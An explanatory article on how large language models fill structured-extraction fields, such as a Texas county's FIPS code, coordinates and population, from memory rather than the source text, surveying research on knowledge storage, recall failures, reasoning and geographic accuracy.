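# Zero-shot extraction by large language models and the facts they supply from memory

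## What does it mean to extract something the text does not say?

In zero-shot extraction, a large language model turns ordinary text into structured data, such as a row in a table, given only an instruction, with no worked examples or further training. The model can also fill in facts that the text does not contain, such as a county's official code, coordinates, or population. These facts come from the model's training, and in the finished record they look the same as the values that came from the text.

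A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, the unit is the token, which may be a word or only a piece of one.) To write a reply, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one given the words before it:

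p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

Pretraining is the long first phase of building a large language model. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. The model picks up facts along with grammar, though nobody enters them by hand at this stage, because it predicts the word after "The capital of Texas is" better if its weights somehow hold the answer. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, without reading it in the prompt. Context is the text that arrives with the request, including any documents or search results.

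Information extraction is the task of turning free text into records with fixed fields. Before large language models, systems generally needed people to label example sentences first. Wei, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *ChatIE*, avoided this by asking ChatGPT which kinds of entity, relation or event a sentence contained and then asking for each kind in turn. Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records*, used GPT-5 to extract 3,572 records of floods, earthquakes and other disasters from over 10,000 documents in PreventionWeb, the United Nations' online library on disaster risk. On 171 documents that people had annotated by hand, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 86.0 out of 100 for hazards, places and years together. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 86.6, and a conventional program that looked for names and matched them to a place list scored 44.2. F1 combines the share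 of extracted items that are right with the share of the right items that were extracted.

Hazards, places and years are things that a disaster report normally contains. A form can also have a box for something it doesn't.

### A flood in Travis County

Suppose a news item contains the sentence "Flooding closed several roads in Travis County, Texas, on Monday." A prompt asks a model to return the event as JSON, a plain-text format in which every field has a name and a value. The fields are county, state, country, county FIPS code, coordinates and population. (FIPS codes are the US government's standard numbers for states and counties.) A correct reply would hold these values:

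| Field | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| County | Travis County | copied |
| State | Texas | copied |
| Country | United States | inferred |
| County FIPS code | 48453 | recalled |
| Coordinates | 30.33, −97.78 | recalled |
| Population | 1,389,670 | recalled |

The model takes a copied value from the text, works out an inferred value from the text, and supplies a recalled value from knowledge stored in its parameters. The JSON lists six values without recording which kind each one is, so a reader can't tell from the file alone.

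The code is the easiest of the recalled values to verify. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Travis County, Texas* page and *County-Based Data Files* both list 48453, as does the state health department's *Texas County Numbers and Public Health Regions*. An identifier, or code, is a string that an official scheme assigns to one thing. An official list is a published table that pairs each identifier with the thing it identifies.

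The first two digits of the code stand for the state and the last three for the county. Texas numbers its 254 counties in roughly alphabetical order (Ellis comes before El Paso, and the "Mc" names come before every other M), and Texas DSHS publishes a formula for converting that number to the federal code: 48000, plus twice the county number, minus one. Travis is number 227, and 48000 + 454 − 1 = 48453. A model could in principle calculate the code instead of recalling it, but it would still need the county number, which the sentence about the flood doesn't contain either.

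Coordinates are messier because a county is an area (Travis has 994 square miles of land) and a single point has to represent it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Gazetteer Files*, a database of place names with their locations and identifiers, provides one such point for each county, which the Bureau's record layouts call an "internal point." The Bureau's *Centers of Population for the 2020 Census* provides another, the average position of the county's residents, and the two may differ. Anyone marking a model's coordinates right or wrong has to choose a reference point first, then decide how many miles of error to allow.

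A county's population depends on the date. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 1,024,266 people in Travis County in 2010 and 1,290,188 in 2020, and estimated 1,363,767 for July 2024 and 1,389,670 for July 2025. A model whose training text ended in 2023 can't have learned the last of these figures. If it answers 1,290,188, it gives the correct count for 2020, which is about 99,000 below the 2025 estimate. The error is partly due to the prompt in the example, which did not specify a year.

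The line between inferred and recalled values is not perfectly sharp. Getting from Texas to the United States also requires a fact about the world that the sentence doesn't contain. But practically any reader can identify the country from the words "Travis County, Texas", while a reader without a list couldn't get the digits 453 from them.

It also matters which text the value came with. Had the reporter written "Travis County (FIPS 48453)", the code would be a copied value. Had the reporter mentioned only the city of Austin, the county would no longer be one: the model would have to supply the fact that Austin is the seat of Travis County. (There is an Austin County in Texas. It is somewhere else, and its code is 48015.)

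### What the text can and cannot check

A program can check a copied value by searching the text for it. "Travis County" is in the sentence, so the value passes. This test is useful and easy to run, but a value can appear in the document and still be wrong for the field. The date in a disaster report may be the date of publication, and a place name may be the territory of the agency that wrote the report.

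Andreozzi and colleagues had each model return snippets of evidence along with the record, then searched the documents for those snippets. The search found 72.0% of GPT-5's snippets word for word, 47.2% of GPT-5.4's and 94.6% of those from DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model. These percentages don't rank the models by honesty, because the instructions allowed paraphrase and a snippet that the search missed could still be faithful to the document. A snippet that it found also might not support the value next to it. GPT-5.4 had the lowest share of the three but the best extraction score of all ten models in the comparison.

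Checking an inferred value means judging whether it follows from the text. "United States" follows from "Texas". If the form had a field for the cause of the flood and the model wrote "heavy rain", the sentence would make that only likely, since flooding from a broken dam also closes roads. A string search can't make this judgement, but a careful reader can make it from the sentence alone.

The sentence can't be used to check a recalled value. It contains neither 48453, the right code, nor 48451, the code of Tom Green County, so any test that compares the output with the text gives the same result for both. A strict rule of deleting whatever the text lacks would remove both codes, and a looser one would keep both. The format doesn't separate them either, since each has five digits and begins with 48. Telling them apart requires a source outside the text, and the obvious one is the official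 list.

### Why people ask for codes anyway

People could avoid this problem by asking only for what the text contains, but they ask for more because a code makes a record more useful.

A county code makes it easier to join tables, which means matching the rows of one to the rows of another. A flood record that has only the words "Travis County" is hard to connect reliably to a map or a table of statistics. Texas DSHS advises against matching tables on county names, because many Texas county names have several spellings, and recommends the county number or the FIPS code instead. The FIPS code also appears across government data. For example, FRED, an economic database that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs, has a series called *Estimate of People of All Ages in Poverty in Travis County, TX*, which covers 1989 to 2024. Its identifier, PEAATX48453A647NCEN, contains the county's code,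 48453. If the flood record includes that code, an analyst can use it instead of the county's name to look up how many poor people live there.

Coordinates likewise let an analyst lay flood records over maps of rivers, hospitals or housing. Turning a place description into coordinates or a gazetteer entry is called geocoding, and a user can leave it to a separate program. Andreozzi and colleagues had the language model return only place names, then sent those to a search service built on OpenStreetMap, a public map database. The service found a match for 81% of them. Asking the language model for everything in one prompt is less work, and a model will often give an answer for the 19% that the service could not place, but that answer may be wrong.

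### Wrong codes and empty fields

A wrong code in the right format can be either invented or misassigned. Texas makes the difference easy to see because its county codes are all the odd numbers from 48001 to 48507. The code 48454 is invented, since it is even and so appears in no official list. A misassigned code, such as 48451, is in the official list but belongs to something else.

The misassigned code does more damage than a nonexistent one. If the flood record contains 48454, the join to the poverty table finds no matching row, and somebody may notice the missing data. With 48451, the join returns the figures for Tom Green County, and nothing in the result looks wrong. This mistake is easy to make in Texas because every odd number in the range is a real county's code. Someone who combines the state's prefix, 48, with the Texas county number, 227, instead of the federal one gets 48227,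 which is the code for Howard County.

Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible statements by a model that are false or have no support. The definition causes some confusion because it leaves open where the support must come from. If it must come from the text, even the correct FIPS code, 48453, is a hallucination. If it can come from anywhere, only the wrong codes, 48451 and 48454, are hallucinations. People who summarise documents tend to want the first reading. Someone who asked for a FIPS code to join tables presumably wants the second, and would be annoyed to get an empty field.

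A model can also abstain, which means leaving a field empty or answering "unknown" instead of giving a value. Abstention was part of zero-shot extraction early on. In the set-up of Wei and colleagues, ChatGPT replied NONE when it found nothing to extract. That reply required a judgment about whether the sentence contained the item. To abstain from recall, a model has to judge whether its own weights hold a code reliably, which is harder. Good calibration would help. If a model's stated confidence matched the share of its answers that turned out correct, a user could discard the codes that came with low confidence.

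Travis County is also an easy case, because it contains the state capital and more than a million people, and its code must appear on many web pages. Most counties are written about far less. A user who extracts records from local news will often need facts from the long tail, which are facts that each appear only rarely in training text.

### Asking a model what it knows

Testing a model's recall with a prompt goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). The researchers observed that a knowledge base, a database of facts in the form (Dante, born-in, Florence), is laborious to build from text. They proposed instead giving a language model a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___." They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap correctly.

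"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" turned facts from several sources into fill-in-the-blank sentences, including up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 types of relation in Wikidata (the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia). Every model then ranked the same vocabulary of about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank. BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, performed best. On a set of general questions, it placed the right word among its top ten 57.1% of the time without consulting a document. A system trained to extract answers from text reached 63.5%.

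That was a surprising result for a program trained only to fill in missing words. But the test was more lenient than the Travis County prompt, because it gave full credit for a correct answer anywhere in the model's top ten, while a JSON field holds one value. It also left out every answer longer than a single token, which would almost certainly have excluded a string like 48453. The test was too harsh in another respect. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence pattern by hand for each relation, found that other wordings sometimes worked better, and concluded that their scores were a lower bound on the facts stored in the models. A model that fails to give a code under one prompt may produce it under another.

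In all of these tests the experimenter was openly asking for a fact from memory. The next year *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) paired the language model with an off-the-shelf search system, so it could draw on retrieved text as well as its weights. A model given an extraction prompt with a FIPS field also draws on both text and weights, though the person who wrote the prompt may have thought they were only asking the model to read.

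## How does a model store a fact and bring it out again?

The code 48453 can get into the flood record only if training left some trace of it in the model's weights. Each time 48453 appears soon after "Travis County" in the training text, pretraining makes the model slightly more likely to produce those digits after the name. One such adjustment has very little effect, but the same pairing appears in census tables, health department lists and map files, and after enough repetitions the correct digits can become the most likely ones.

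This step is hardly in dispute, since it is how developers train the models. Outsiders can also see facts appear in newer models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university whose challenges have idiosyncratic titles. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the titles. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from more than one year. This is only an anecdote, since the models came from different companies and differed in much besides their training text, but titles like these are very hard to guess.

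### Keys and values

Researchers are less certain where in the weights a fact ends up. Large language models are generally transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which every layer revises. The attention part of the layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then works on each token's list separately, and researchers usually suspect that facts are stored in this part.

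Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward part has almost the same form as a key-value memory, a lookup table in which a query that matches a key brings back the value beside it. Leaving out constant terms, its output for a hidden state x is

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_d v_d, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Each key k and each value v is a list of weights. The layer compares x with every key, and f turns each comparison into a coefficient m, which is large for a good match and small or zero for a poor one. The layer then multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. In the simplest picture, one key matches the hidden state for "Travis County" in a request for a FIPS code, and its value makes 48453 more likely.

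The formula describes what the layer computes, but what the keys and values hold has to be found by experiment. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Five years later, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presented the layer's role in retrieving knowledge as one interpretation among others. The picture of one key per fact is almost certainly too simple. A layer usually has four times as many keys as there are numbers in a hidden state, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state would have about 524,000 keys, which must also serve for grammar and everything else.

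Experiments that interfere with a model give better evidence than a resemblance between formulas. Li credits Meng and colleagues (2022) with causally locating individual facts in transformers and editing them. If changing a few weights changes the model's answer about one fact, those weights matter to the answer, but they may only pass on information stored elsewhere. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question how reliably researchers can tell what a model has stored by examining its internals.

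### From the name to the digits

When the model reads the flood report in a prompt, attention combines information from "Travis", "County" and "Texas" in the hidden states, and the feed-forward layers add the values whose keys match those states. By the time the model reaches the FIPS field, the last hidden state must contain enough information to favour 48453 over every other code.

Researchers test for such information with a probe, a simple formula that they fit to predict an attribute from hidden states alone. In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England staff working paper, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) ran phrases as short as "Orange County, California in 2019" through Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, nearly all of which are weights). Adding a summary of the hidden states to standard methods for filling gaps in tables of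 county statistics cut the average error by 14%. So a county's name is enough to bring up some information about its economy. In a related test with fuller prompts, probes on the fifth of the model's 32 layers did worse than probes on later layers, as one would expect if the network adds attributes to a name in stages.

A working probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. On that question, Buckmann and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who disturbed a model's internal representations of places and found a causal link to its written output. There is fairly good evidence that names call up attributes, but weaker evidence about exactly which weights supply them.

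The model still has to write the code one token at a time, and this step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note in *Inside-Out* that a model can produce a wrong answer even while giving the right one a higher probability overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model splits codes into a three-digit token and a two-digit token. It gives "484" a probability of 0.4 and then "53" a probability of 0.9, for a total of 0.36 for the right code, 48453. It gives "482" a probability of 0.5 and then "27" a probability of 0.3, for a total of 0.15 for 48227, Howard County. A program that always picks the most likely next token starts with "482" and can no longer reach the right code.

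### Is there enough room?

Perhaps a model gets codes wrong because there are too many of them to store. This is easy to check with information theory. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In Li's example, an institution could have been founded in any of about 500 years, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

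Li cites two estimates of how many bits a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025, a different Li) estimated about 2 bits per parameter by training transformers on synthetic facts. Because they made up the facts, they could calculate how much information the facts contained and compare what a model had learned with its size. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They separated memorising particular training data from learning general patterns, and found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise.

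The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, is a good case to try because its codes are arbitrary. It gives each of 42,854 terms a seven-digit number. Apoptosis, the orderly death of a cell, has the code GO:0006915, and nothing about dying cells suggests those digits. Seven digits allow ten million numbers, so:

- one code takes log₂ 10,000,000 ≈ 23.25 bits
- all the codes take 42,854 × 23.25 ≈ 996,000 bits
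- at 2 bits per parameter, that is 996,000 ÷ 2 ≈ 498,000 parameters

At 3.6 bits per parameter, this would take about 277,000 parameters. Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, has about 16,000 times the larger estimate. County codes need even less space. The state determines the first two digits, so the roughly 3,140 US counties need about 10 bits each, or 16,000 parameters in total. The alphabetical numbering would reduce that further.

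This is a best case, because it counts only the digits, leaving out whatever a model needs to recognise the terms, and the figure of 2 bits assumes ideal training. Real training is less efficient. By Li's account, Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. But even if the codes took up a hundred times the calculated space, they would fill less than 1% of Llama 3 8B. Lack of space therefore can't explain why a large model gets a Gene Ontology code wrong. Either training never put the code into the weights, or the model fails to retrieve it.

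### Judging a model's size by its facts

Li reasoned that if facts take up capacity, the number of obscure facts a model can state should indicate its size. This is useful because most leading companies keep their models' sizes secret. Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, on subjects such as the founding years of museums and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Li set the tiers using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't.

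Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Some of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. Their total size predicted their scores better than the number of weights used per token, which suggests that facts are spread over all the experts.

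Reading the line backwards gives an estimate of a closed model's size. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which corresponds to 3.5 trillion, so a difference of two points raises the estimate by about a third. The estimate also depends on how answers are scored and which questions are included. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and they flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered their estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, though they told readers not to trust that number either. Li conceded that the method could not reliably size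 closed models. The revised version, which gives the 4.7 trillion figure, no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. It still underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer, because declining scores the same as a wrong answer.

One finding is much more robust than the size estimates. At a given number of parameters, newer open-weight models did no better on these questions than older ones. The trend was 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the corresponding result in the first version held in every rerun by Sturb and LawrenceC. Reasoning ability per parameter has risen quickly over the same period. So someone who replaces a large model with a newer small one that reasons equally well may get the same quality of reading but fewer memorized codes.

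### Stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't produce. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and asked 13 models ten questions about each one, repeating each question eight times.

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer. The model either continued the passage or answered a direct question at the end of it. This is close to how the fact would have appeared in training. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. It counted as known if more than half were right on each of four ordinary questions asked without the passage. Two of these questions ran in reverse, such as "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"

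GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered directly, and 11–12% even when they could first write out their reasoning. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two and as known only after four out of four. But on forward questions alone, GPT-5 without reasoning still recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. A hundred-word passage might also help a model work out an answer it never stored, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude anything guessable. The more serious limit for codes is that Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, so the experiment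 doesn't show that 95% of Gene Ontology codes are in any model's weights.

It does suggest how a model could hold a county's code and still fill in the field incorrectly. In training text, the code 48453 has probably often appeared in a table, between the rows for Tom Green and Trinity counties. A JSON field after a news item about a flood looks nothing like that table, so a model that could continue the table correctly might still get the field wrong. Rewording the prompt may not help much. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, whereas Petroni and colleagues did see an effect in the models of 2019.

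*Inside-Out* looks for the same gap with probes. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it had not come up. They ranked these candidates by signals visible from outside, such as the probability the model gave each answer, and separately by a probe on the hidden states. Each method's score is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which it ranks the right one higher.

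One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Three pairs were ranked correctly using the model's own probabilities, and all eight using the probe. Across all the questions, the probe scored 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best outside signal, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

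In 9% of the questions (7.2% under a stricter test), the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Asking repeatedly may therefore not be enough to get a code from a model. Taking the most common of the 1,000 answers gave 22.0% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for a single answer generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. The probe's results call for caution because recognising the right answer in a list is easier than producing it, and the probe had learned from about 2,000 other questions what right answers look like in the hidden states.

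### What hidden states reveal about counties

In the Bank of England study, Buckmann and colleagues made a similar comparison for US counties. They gave Llama 3 8B sentences to complete, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and compared the number it wrote with an estimate from a probe on the hidden state at the last word. They always tested the probe on counties in states that it had not been trained on. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the estimates put the counties in exactly the right order and 0 means they are no help in ordering them.

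| County statistic, 2019 | Probe on hidden state | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Personal income per head | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GDP per head | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Share of mortgages 90 or more days late | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The model's written answers were slightly more accurate than the probe's estimates for the most commonly quoted statistics. The probe was much more accurate for obscure ones, and the written answers for businesses per head were nearly useless. The comparison slightly favored the probe, because it was given true values for other counties and the model was not. But the probe often needed only a few dozen examples, which suggests that most of its information came from the hidden states.

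The probe recovers only an estimate, however. The model's written answers gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, while the probe's estimates were close but not exact. A close estimate is good enough for income or rent but useless for an identifier, since a near miss such as 48451 is another county's code. Hidden states can contain a good general impression of a county without containing its code.

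### Why reasoning helps

Many current models can write intermediate text, usually called reasoning, before they answer. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but could not recall directly. Why it helps is less obvious here than with a long calculation, because a plain fact has no steps to work through.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated the cause using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model 2,000 mostly simple factual questions and sampled up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to get the right answer at least once, and the gap often grew with more attempts. Reasoning therefore helped the models recall answers that they almost never gave without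 it.

Some of the benefit of reasoning does not depend on its content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, after the filler. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, which apparently helps it find the fact. On the first set, filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

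The rest of the benefit comes from related facts. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. It got the answer right after first listing the earlier kings, but not after a meaningless string of the same length. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this idea in *From Storage to Access*. They trained one model to write out linking facts, then gave those facts to a model without this training to answer the question. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. It also rose from 27.6% to 33.9% on four sets not used in training, so the method had probably not just taught the model the answers.

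A model could look for a county code in the same way, by reciting the Texas counties and their numbers until it reaches Travis. A Gene Ontology term has no such obvious sequence leading up to it. The method also depends on the recited facts being right. Leaving one county out of the list, for example, would give every later county its neighbour's code. In *Thinking to Recall*, 71.1% of answers on one question set were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

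## How well do models recall geographic codes and coordinates?

A model is more likely to get a geographic code right if part of the code follows from the place's name, and coding schemes differ a lot in how much they base codes on names.

County FIPS codes are partly predictable. In most states, including Texas, the federal standard *Counties and Equivalent Entities of the United States* (National Institute of Standards and Technology, 1990) assigns counties odd numbers in alphabetical order, starting at 001. These numbers are unique only within a state, so the full code adds a state prefix. Autauga County, Alabama, is 01001, and Apache County, Arizona, is 04001. The prefixes are also in alphabetical order, from 01 for Alabama to 56 for Wyoming.

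Someone who knows these rules can narrow down a code without having memorized it. A random guess among the Texas codes has a 1-in-254 chance of being right. But only ten Texas counties begin with T, from Tarrant (439) to Tyler (457), so someone who knows that range has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the code for Travis. Delaware has only three counties, and the rules give every code exactly: Kent is 001, New Castle 003 and Sussex 005.

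The pattern also has exceptions, which a model will get wrong if it follows the pattern too closely. The odd numbers leave room for new counties, so when La Paz County split off from Yuma County, Arizona, in 1983, it got the number 012, between Greenlee (011) and Maricopa (013). Hawaii's list includes Kalawao, an easily forgotten county with no government of its own. Anyone who leaves it out will give its number, 005, to Kauai, and Kauai's number, 007, to Maui. Virginia's independent cities have a separate series that begins at 510, so Richmond County is 51159 and the city of Richmond is 51760. A news report that says only "Richmond" almost certainly means the city, but a model filling in a county field could easily write the county's code.

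Two-letter country codes are easier for models to recall. The international standard, ISO 3166, mostly takes them from the country's name, as in FR for France and BR for Brazil. Some come from the name in another language, such as DE for Germany (Deutschland) and CH for Switzerland (Confoederatio Helvetica). There are only about 250 of these codes, and they are widely used, including in web addresses and on shipping forms.

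The US government once had its own two-letter country codes, in a standard called FIPS 10-4, and many of them conflict with the ISO 3166 codes. CH was China in FIPS 10-4. AU is Australia in ISO 3166 but was Austria in FIPS 10-4. GA is Gabon in ISO 3166 but was the Gambia in FIPS 10-4, and it is also the postal abbreviation for the state of Georgia. The government withdrew FIPS 10-4 in 2008, but old data files still contain its codes, so models have probably seen both meanings in training. A prompt that asks only for a "country code" doesn't specify the scheme, and a model that uses the wrong one will often misassign the code.

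At the other extreme, GeoNames, a public gazetteer with millions of entries, assigns each place an ID number unrelated to its name or position. A model can give the right number only if it has memorized it.

Small errors matter less in coordinates than in any code, because nearby places have similar coordinates. If a model can place a town only in central Texas, it can still answer 30 and −97 and be roughly right. A wrong digit near the end of a latitude moves the point by only a few metres.

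### An early result with telephone area codes

Evidence that language models learn arbitrary geographic codes goes back at least to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that was tiny by current standards. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) studied how much of GPT-2's writing was new and found 190 phone numbers that did not appear in its training text. GPT-2 produced these numbers without being asked for them, while continuing web pages, some of which called for contact details.

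The first three digits of a North American phone number are an area code, which identifies a region but has no visible connection to its name. In 77 cases, the text around a phone number written by GPT-2 made clear where the number should be from, and the area code matched the place in 54 (70%). In comparable text by people, 55 of 56 matched. Some of GPT-2's errors were fairly close, such as twice giving Philadelphia the area code of Pittsburgh, which is about 300 miles away in the same state. Others were much further off, such as giving a number for Lubbock, Texas, an area code from Westchester County, New York.

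A small model had therefore learned many arbitrary codes just by predicting text, but it still got three in ten wrong. Area codes are also a fairly easy case, because there are only a few hundred and each appears in a huge number of phone numbers.

### How far off are recalled coordinates?

Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, tested three large open-weight models on 1,000 places from English Wikipedia. They gave each model a place's name and country and asked first for the coordinates of its centre, then for its bounding box, the smallest rectangle of latitudes and longitudes that encloses the place. In a third test, they withheld the name and asked the model to work out the box from a description of where the place was in relation to others, whose correct coordinates they supplied. The prompts included two worked examples, so this was not strictly zero-shot. The table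 gives the average error in kilometres.

| Model | Centre, from name | Box, from name | Box, from description and nearby coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 326 | 333 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 215 | 222 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 217 | 264 | 92 |

An error of 215 km is a little less than the distance from Austin to Houston. But the table gives averages, which a few very large errors can raise a lot. Masis and O'Connor found that models from both families sometimes got a plus or minus sign wrong. Without its minus sign, Travis County's longitude of −97.78 puts the county in eastern Tibet, about 13,000 km away. One error of that size among 1,000 answers adds 13 km to the average, and fifteen add nearly 200 km. The typical error may therefore have been much smaller than the averages in the table.

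The small errors in the last column are only weak evidence that the models reason well about space. The coordinates in the prompt already placed the answer in the right area, and the models often just used the highest and lowest of them as the edges of the box. The resulting boxes matched the real ones poorly, with a best F1 score for overlapping area of about 0.25 out of 1. The errors more strongly suggest that a few correct numbers in the prompt are more useful than what these models remember.

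Even without any coordinates, all three models did much better with a description of the place than they had with its name. When they got only the description, with the name withheld, the average error of their boxes was 115 km for Qwen 72B, 120 km for Llama 70B and 69 km for Llama 405B. Presumably the descriptions mentioned other places that the models knew better. That is encouraging for extraction, because news reports often mention a small place along with larger ones nearby.

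Masis and O'Connor built a method on these results. A geoparser, a program that finds place names in text and links them to a map database, looks up the places mentioned in the description, and the language model uses their coordinates to work out the box. To test the idea under ideal conditions, they took the coordinates directly from OpenStreetMap. Compared with using the description alone, this reduced the average error from 115 to 36 km for Qwen 72B and from 120 to 83 km for Llama 70B, but Llama 405B's error rose from 69 to 92 km. Llama 405B may already have had enough geographic knowledge that the extra coordinates mostly led it to copy them.

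Real geoparsers also make mistakes. Masis and O'Connor fine-tuned a small model, Llama 8B, on 13,000 examples. Its average error was 28 km with perfect coordinates but 152 km with coordinates from Google Maps. That was worse than a version trained to work without coordinates, which had an average error of 89 km.

The most direct comparison of lookup with memory used Qwen3 14B, which had also been trained further. Its average error was 241 km when the coordinates came from Google Maps, 628 km when Llama 70B supplied them from memory, and 1,944 km for a version without any coordinates. However, the model produced a box for only 91% of the descriptions when the coordinates were looked up, compared with 96% when they were recalled.

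### The effect of a model's settings

Many organisations run open-weight models on their own computers, often in compressed form, and compression can affect recall. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (2026), Decoupes and Guille asked 29 versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in France. The best, Mistral Small 24B, had an average error of 87 km. That isn't very good for towns of this size, which have all had plenty written about them.

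Some of this error again came from minus signs. Western France lies west of the Greenwich meridian, so its longitudes are negative, but some Mistral and Llama models seemed unable to write negative longitudes. Their answers mirrored Brittany across the meridian. The same mistake would move Brest, near Brittany's western tip, about 660 km east into Champagne. Scoring also added some error, because models with 7 billion parameters or fewer sometimes wrote unusual characters that made the scoring program cut coordinates off at whole degrees. One degree of latitude is about 111 km.

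Quantization, the usual way of compressing a model, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Decoupes and Guille compared 16-bit weights with 8-bit and 4-bit ones and found that quantization made the coordinates substantially worse. They also fitted probes to the models' hidden states for 100 of the towns and tested them on the other 900. By this measure, models of 70 and 72 billion parameters with 4-bit weights did no better than models of 7 or 14 billion with 16-bit weights. They recommend using the largest model that fits in memory without quantization. However, they tried only one quantization program, and more careful methods might reduce accuracy less.

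Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also appeared to reduce accuracy. Among the larger models, the versions without it usually gave better coordinates, but among models below 7 billion parameters, only the tuned versions gave usable answers. The lower accuracy is a drawback for extraction, which depends on a model following instructions about fields and formats.

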